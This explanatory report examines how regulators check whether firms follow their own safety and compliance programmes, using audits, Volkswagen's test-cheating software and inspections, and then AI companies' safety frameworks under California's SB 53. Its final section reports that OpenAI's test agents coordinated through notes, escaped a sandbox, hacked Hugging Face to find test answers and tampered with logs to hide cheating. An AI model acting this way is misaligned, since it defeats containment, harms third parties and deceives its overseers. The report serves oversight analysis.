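Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. According to the brief, the reductions came from the worst polluters, which were also the factories the regulator had been most likely to punish. Some factories had reportedly installed pollution controls under pressure from the regulator but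 left them off to save money, so they could cut emissions by turning them on.

This is unusually strong evidence, because factories were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers measured the pollution themselves. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. About a third of factories in both groups never submitted an audit report, and most of those went unpunished. The new system cost roughly $580 more per factory each year, $400 for proper audits and $180 for the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per factory. Their results later led Gujarat's regulator to change its audit rules.

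The method has limits that a bigger budget wouldn't remove. It worked because an engineer could go back a few days later and measure the same thing. An auditor's opinion that a firm has a healthy safety culture can't be checked this way, because there is no true value to compare it with. Random assignment also needs a supply of competent auditors who don't depend on the industry for other work. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use.

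### Which auditors report more violations

Supply-chain audits offer weaker evidence on a wider scale. Clothing and electronics brands send auditors into their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before. Less trained, less experienced and all-male teams also reported fewer.

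The result on payment fits the Gujarat trial, and the result on repeat visits supports rotating auditors. But nobody rechecked these factories, so a team that reports more violations may be more thorough or may be stricter about trivial ones. The companies also chose which auditors to send where. Short and her co-authors adjusted for many differences between factories but couldn't adjust for a buyer's hunch that a particular factory needed the best team.

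Their study adds that how auditors are paid isn't the whole problem. A regulator could pay them from a central fund and still get lenient reports from a badly trained team that has come to know the factory manager.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

If a regulator can measure the harm directly, it may not need to judge the programme or trust an auditor. Car emissions look like an ideal case. Before a company can sell a model in the United States, a car has to pass a laboratory test. Its wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knows.

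From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA, it used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

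The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this fraud while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits on real roads. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The Volkswagen Jetta and Passat had both passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

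The road tests didn't show why the cars polluted so much. After the engineers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. It had sold nearly 500,000 of the cars in the United States, and the company said about 11 million worldwide had the cheating software.

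A manufacturer can legally exploit a fixed test by designing a car to do well at the speeds and temperatures tested and paying less attention to others. In 2014 the same research group found that modern European diesels from several manufacturers emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit on the road. Where the software was legal, this was a means-ends gap, because the cars followed the rules without keeping emissions low in normal driving. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017, although it at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

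Volkswagen misled regulators for six years, but road tests of only three cars, with instruments in the boot, cast doubt on its certificates. The tests worked because the company's software couldn't detect them, and it helped that the results were easy to compare with a legal limit. A regulator that measures the right thing under conditions the firm can't predict will notice either kind of gap, although finding the cause may take much longer.

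### Tests that employees can't recognise

People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Garrett and Mitchell therefore recommend blind tests, in which a firm gives employees a realistic problem without telling them it is a test. A bank could plant a suspicious transaction, and a construction company could have someone ask one of its managers abroad for a bribe. If the firm trains only half its branches and then tests all of them, it can learn whether the training changed how employees respond.

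In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had been trained, and the airports had the required equipment and procedures, so an inspector using a checklist would have found little wrong.

Blind tests stop working if staff learn to spot them. A forensic laboratory in Houston planted test cases among its fingerprint examiners' real cases and gave a Starbucks card to any examiner who correctly identified one. An examiner who guessed wrong paid the chief executive a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what gave the tests away and could make them harder to spot.

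These tests are cheap, but they mainly suit routine decisions by individual employees. A firm can test whether a clerk reports a strange payment, but it is much harder to test whether the board would halt a profitable product after a safety warning, because the directors would have to believe the warning was real.

### Insiders

Employees may know things that no document contains. In the furniture factory, the sprayers could tell an inspector that vapour collects in the pit and that the managers know it. Employees are also best placed to say whether a gap is deliberate.

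In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the study could count only frauds that someone discovered.

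Whistleblowers often face retaliation. In 82% of the cases in which an employee's name was known, they said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. This is why the Justice Department's guidance covers retaliation and governments offer whistleblowers money. The department plans to expand this approach to business fraud, as Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*.

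Many firms have their own hotlines, which the sentencing guidelines encourage. In a later study, Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone number or a bounced email, at about a fifth of them. A regulator could repeat this test in an afternoon and catch a gap between policy and practice that a review of the compliance manual would miss.

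A working hotline may receive no calls because staff have nothing to report, but also because they are afraid or have stopped noticing a hazard they pass every day. Insiders can reveal a means-ends gap only if one of them has seen it. Nobody preparing the Nimrod's safety case, for instance, noticed that fuel could reach the hot duct.

### Visits without warning

An inspector who arrives unannounced gives managers no time to fill in missing log entries. US judges can order a convicted company to accept surprise visits from probation officers or experts, though Garrett and Mitchell say corporate probation is usually unsupervised.

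Unannounced inspections of American hospitals last several days, so staff can change how they work once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these inspections with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. Of those admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted at other times. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. The differences are small, but they suggest that staff take more care when inspectors are in the building, and that inspectors therefore see slightly safer care than patients normally receive.

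More inspections don't necessarily reduce harm, either. In a separate part of the Gujarat trial, the researchers raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent those factories more than twice as many violation notices, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

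Duflo and colleagues think the visits had little effect because a notice is still several steps away from a penalty. That may be right, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that inspections work less well than better audits. It is compatible with a fall in pollution of up to about 0.26 standard deviations, more than the 0.21 that followed the audit reform. The finding also doesn't contradict the evidence that regular surveillance helps firms keep their promises to police themselves, since most of the factories in Gujarat hadn't made such a promise.

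### Which gap each method can find

The table compares the methods. The costs are rough, and only Gujarat provides a real estimate.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost | Gap it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the programme | Budgets, pay, past decisions and what managers say about them | Weeks of skilled staff time, usually after a suspected crime | Mostly policy-practice |
| Randomly assigned auditors, with rechecks | Whether reported measurements are true | About $580 more per factory a year in Gujarat | Policy-practice, and means-ends if the auditor measures the harm itself |
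| Measuring results under unpredictable conditions | The harm in ordinary use | Low for a few cars, but prohibitive if the harm is rare | Both, though not the cause |
| Blind tests | What employees do when a problem comes up | Low for routine tasks | Policy-practice, and training that doesn't change conduct |
| Insiders | Hazards and deceptions that nobody wrote down | Rewards, protection and time spent on weak tips | Both, if someone has noticed the problem |
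| Unannounced visits | Conditions on the day | Inspectors' time and travel | Mostly policy-practice |

Most of the methods that are easiest to use on any firm find policy-practice gaps rather than means-ends gaps. Even rechecking an auditor's measurements can miss a means-ends gap. In the furniture factory, an engineer who repeated the reading at head height would get the same low number and confirm that the log was accurate.

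Tips from insiders and independent measurements work better together than either does alone. A tip from a sprayer could send an inspector to the pit, where a portable meter would show within minutes whether the solvent vapour was concentrated enough to ignite. The inspector can identify this danger before an explosion because engineers know the concentration at which the vapour ignites. Where nobody yet knows which measurement would give warning of a disaster, an inspector with access to the whole building still won't know what to measure.

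## What AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Nobody can reliably measure the chance that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. Governments now require large AI companies to write safety frameworks, and California requires them to follow what they write, but these laws don't limit the danger itself. How much they restrain a company depends on what it promises in its framework.

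### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) counts twelve companies that kept the promise and six that did not.

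California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made the practice a legal duty. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits this duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

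This is management-based regulation, since the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. It goes further than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which doesn't require a firm to carry out its plan. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a single failure might count as several violations.

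SB 53 penalises broken promises but sets no minimum for how precise they must be. Suppose one furniture factory promises to stop spraying when the vapour reaches a tenth of the concentration at which it ignites, and another promises to "take appropriate action" if vapour levels become concerning. An inspector with a meter could show that the first factory had broken its promise but would struggle to show that the second had, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

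The law also largely adopted what the industry had already designed, much as the sentencing guidelines followed the defence contractors' agreement. The legislature's findings describe frameworks as an existing industry practice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what many leading companies already did. But under the law, a company can no longer quietly drop its framework when competition intensifies, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

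The European Union asks for something similar. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. This gives the Office some basis for rejecting a framework that commits the developer to too little.

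Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Separate documents let a company try out stricter promises without risking a fine, but they may also leave the Attorney General unable to enforce its most detailed promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

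A court may not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a voluntary policy could count as one. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

### How specific the documents are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers finding what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks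 them.

Each criterion received a score from 0% to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

The last column of the table combines the highest mark any company received on each criterion. It shows what a company could score by copying its competitors' best promises.

| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best marks combined |
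|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Eight scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. The median score on safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

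These low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure only what a company wrote. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The score wouldn't reveal this means-ends gap.

A company can also raise its score just by writing more. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in model capability scored highest. Those companies may have good practices that the leaders could copy, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. One of those companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write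 G42's framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists graded the companies in six areas. Not every panellist graded every area, and each could decide which evidence mattered most. The institute averaged their grades.

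Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework and received a D- or an F. The panel complained that few of the thresholds were quantitative and that few companies gave anyone independent the power to stop a release.

The index is only a partly independent check on the SaferAI study. The panel did its own grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. One panellist also leads Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panellists disagreed.

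### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Some of the changes made the companies' promises harder to check.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI: outside experts | Would test the safeguards | May receive unredacted documents |
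| Google DeepMind: the safety case | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

A company that publishes a vaguer framework may still have tightened its internal practice, and the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updated framework with covering more risks, including manipulation and misalignment. But neither company clearly justified the weaker wording, so outsiders couldn't tell what had prompted it. Both revisions came before SB 53 required such a justification.

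Anthropic published its reasons when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues cite this explanation as a good example of how to revise a framework. One of the institute's panellists thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These judgements are compatible, because a company can explain openly why it is promising less.

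Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If every company has such a clause, one company that weakens its safeguards can lower standards across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. But a company that holds to a fixed threshold may lose business to less careful competitors without making the public much safer.

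### The defence of loose wording

Companies can reasonably argue for leaving some things open, because the science of AI risk is young and a precise promise may turn out to be the wrong one. Anthropic argues that transparency laws shouldn't lock in technical methods that may stop making sense. If a company promises to add safeguards when a model passes a particular test, later models may pass it so easily that the result provides little information about how dangerous they are. The company would then have to keep a useless promise or break it. Wijen has the same worry about uniform standards, since a factory that follows one faithfully may have to install its meter in the wrong place.

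Promising safeguards that don't exist yet carries a similar risk. Nobody has shown how to guarantee control of a highly capable model, so a company that commits to a method now might be choosing one that fails. Admitting that the problem is unsolved is more honest than writing what Clarke called a fantasy document.

This argument is strongest for risk analysis, where even a company that combined the best existing promises would score only 28%, and much weaker for governance, where such a company would score 75%. A company can name the committee that can delay a release, appoint an executive responsible for risk, or hire an auditor without new science. For most of these arrangements, at least one competitor has already published a firm promise. Yet nine of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

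A precise promise also needn't be permanent. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "living document", and its changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. A company that can revise its policy this often could write a specific rule and correct it when the evidence changes. It could also relax each rule shortly before a new model would break it, but outsiders could at least see what had changed.

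### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with a high rating until it has put safeguards in place. OpenAI listed safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and a programme that gives trusted users more access.

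The dispute was over a different set of safeguards, meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special measures to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these measures. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which had taken effect weeks earlier.

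OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to OpenAI, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had included this interpretation in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model didn't need the safeguards because it had not shown such autonomy.

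The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had read the documents and said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him.

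OpenAI's case therefore depends on a reading of the text and on a factual claim about the model. The factual claim is hard to check. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used proxy tests, which measure something easier that may indicate autonomy. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without that group, though the board can reverse them.

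OpenAI also responded differently to uncertainty about two capabilities of the same model. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's system card, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but applied the associated safeguards anyway. OpenAI had no definitive test of autonomy either, but it concluded that the model did not reach that threshold. The proxy tests may have justified this conclusion, but a company that always resolved doubt in favor of safety would have applied the extra safeguards for autonomy too.

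Krawiec compared a vague law to an incomplete contract, whose gaps firms help to fill. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the conditions. A court could overrule the company only if the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

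Ambiguity might help OpenAI defend its claim that it had complied, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court might also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification explained the rule or changed it, since a material change would have required OpenAI to revise the framework and publish a justification.

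The case doesn't establish that OpenAI's practice departed from its policy, because the two sides disagree about what the policy was. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts questioned the same kind of safeguard again in July, this time for models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument if, before testing the model, it had named the proxy tests and scores that would count as long-range autonomy. Critics might still have thought the tests were poor, but anyone could have compared the results with the scores OpenAI had named.

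### Which documents staff find useful

Frameworks and system cards also depend on the people who must supply the evidence for them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how staff at a small AI company responded to 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. In a 90-minute workshop, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed how they might meet each requirement, then ranked the proposals by likely benefit and effort.

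The developers liked the requirement to log what the system does. They already wanted better logs for tracing faults, because customers often described errors incompletely, and one tool could serve both purposes. They also valued clear instructions for users. But they saw little benefit in technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance, which they placed in a category called "Money Pit", meaning high effort and low impact. They said technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance.

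Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement when they can see how it helps users or their own work, and tend to treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors. The company's AI management system was already certified under ISO 42001, a standard for an organisation's processes. Yet before the workshop, most of the governance work existed in one officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used.

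Eight people at one startup can't represent the industry, and the company's products weren't in the AI Act's high-risk category. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but may have made colleagues more polite about his work. Even so, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and resources.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems, and its findings are broadly similar. Before about 2022, many teams didn't document their work on fairness, transparency and similar goals. Later studies found more standard procedures and designated staff, and some employers now count good documentation towards performance targets. But practitioners struggled to keep records up to date as models changed, and some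 studies raised concerns that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise.

Most of the evidence in this review comes from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies also concentrated on topics such as fairness and explainability, so their findings may not apply to the teams that test for dangerous capabilities at the largest companies.

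If the pattern holds there, regulators should be wary of relying on documents that a company writes only for them. The logs that engineers use to find faults may be better evidence, because inaccurate logs would make the company's own work harder.

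## Whether AI companies do what their safety documents say

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI had already published two documents describing how it contained and monitored its models, and it later published a detailed account of what went wrong. Outsiders can therefore compare its promises with its conduct more closely than they can for most companies.

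OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, so they could use tools and take many steps without human direction. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol contributed.

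### What OpenAI had written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy. If a model rates "High" in cybersecurity, the company has to isolate its workloads and have on-call staff watch security logs around the clock. Before large-scale internal use, the company also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI's examples include limiting internet access and having another AI supervise the agents, but it calls them illustrative.

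A year before the attack, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use, but called the document "underspecified" and objected that it didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI published its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code. In it, the company says it runs models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, "with restricted egress by default", meaning little access to outside networks. It says it monitors these environments continuously and has a plan for escalating safety incidents. The sentence about sandboxes appears under the heading of insider threats, so it may be aimed more at disloyal staff than at the models. The framework's risk assessments mainly cover models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases"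 those it uses internally.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident to May, when agents in training discovered they could leave notes for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in this service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

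On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and told its maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

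Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have" instead of "could have".

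### Ignored or inadequate

| What OpenAI had written | What happened | Ignored or inadequate? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs models in sandboxes with restricted network access | The sandbox existed, but agents got out through the software service | Followed, but inadequate |
| It monitors its environments continuously | Security tools raised alerts, but the monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests | Too vague to say |
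| On-call staff detect incidents and respond rapidly | Staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue | Followed in form |
| Staff escalate potential safety incidents as appropriate | One team saw the problem in May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't grasp its significance | Possibly ignored |

The sandbox is a means-ends gap. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about.

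Monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI had software that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this software on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run that used tools. Neither framework had clearly promised to monitor every run this way, but someone who read that OpenAI monitored its environments continuously could easily have assumed that the software covered every run.

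OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff received one but let the test continue.

The last row of the table is the most likely case of a company not following its own policy. OpenAI now says it is strengthening its incident plan "and how we put it into practice", which suggests that staff hadn't always followed the plan well. But OpenAI hasn't published the plan, so outsiders can't check whether it required the team that noticed the problem in May to report it to security leaders.

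Part of the cause was outside the containment plans. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the attack. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying riskier ways to get the answer, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such cheating. The Preparedness Framework's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model don't include checking whether the model's tasks can be solved. As with the vapour in the furniture factory's pit, staff could have followed every listed precaution without checking for this hazard.

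Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved, and that some tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so it is better evidence about the agents than about how staff handled the warnings in May and June. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused the investigators anything they requested.

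### Whether the model was "Critical"

The Preparedness Framework has a higher cybersecurity rating than "High". A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets.

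OpenAI has to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune reported that several safety experts thought the models had crossed this line. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework suggested they had. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. Its technical report later gave the experts some support by describing the incident as proof that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

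But Johnston also pointed out that OpenAI could dispute the rating. Nobody outside the company could say whether the flaws the agents used covered "all severity levels". The definition also refers to what a model can do, whereas this attack combined what many agents had discovered. A thousand copies that share what they find may be able to do things that one copy can't, and the definition doesn't specify which to rate.

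On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. It had therefore not given the Hugging Face model that rating. The rating would have made little practical difference by then, since OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the Hugging Face model on 25 July.

It would have mattered before the attack. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous the model was, so the framework tied the safeguards for the test to a rating that the test was supposed to help determine. The company could avoid this problem by assuming the worst until a test rules it out. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. By 6 July, the company also knew that agents had found a previously unknown flaw and used it to take over an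 internal service. One flaw doesn't meet the definition of Critical, but it was a good reason to test the model in a stronger sandbox.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue, as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that the model behind this attack lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston told Fortune that the model clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. OpenAI would be reading its framework narrowly if it replied that a test with about 1,200 agents running isn't the "large-scale internal deployment" the framework mentions.

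### The missing risk ratings

In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation about what OpenAI published. The Frontier Governance Framework divides risk into four categories: cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers for most of them. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53.

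OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had published Astra's Critical rating. But the Midas Project says the framework contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether it promised a tier for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory, so a lawyer could argue that it made no such promise. But it also wrote that it publishes details of these assessments when a model launches, and it listed loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates.

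If the Midas Project is right, anyone could find this gap between OpenAI's policy and its practice by comparing two public documents. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI never assessed the risk, since the company may have done so privately. OpenAI could answer that part of the allegation by releasing the assessments with their original dates.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents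 more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

The state still has to prove these allegations. The complaint differs from OpenAI's own account on how the company learned that it had lost control. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, which helped confirm the link. The emails and alert logs should show which version is right.

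California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer misled by a false assurance.

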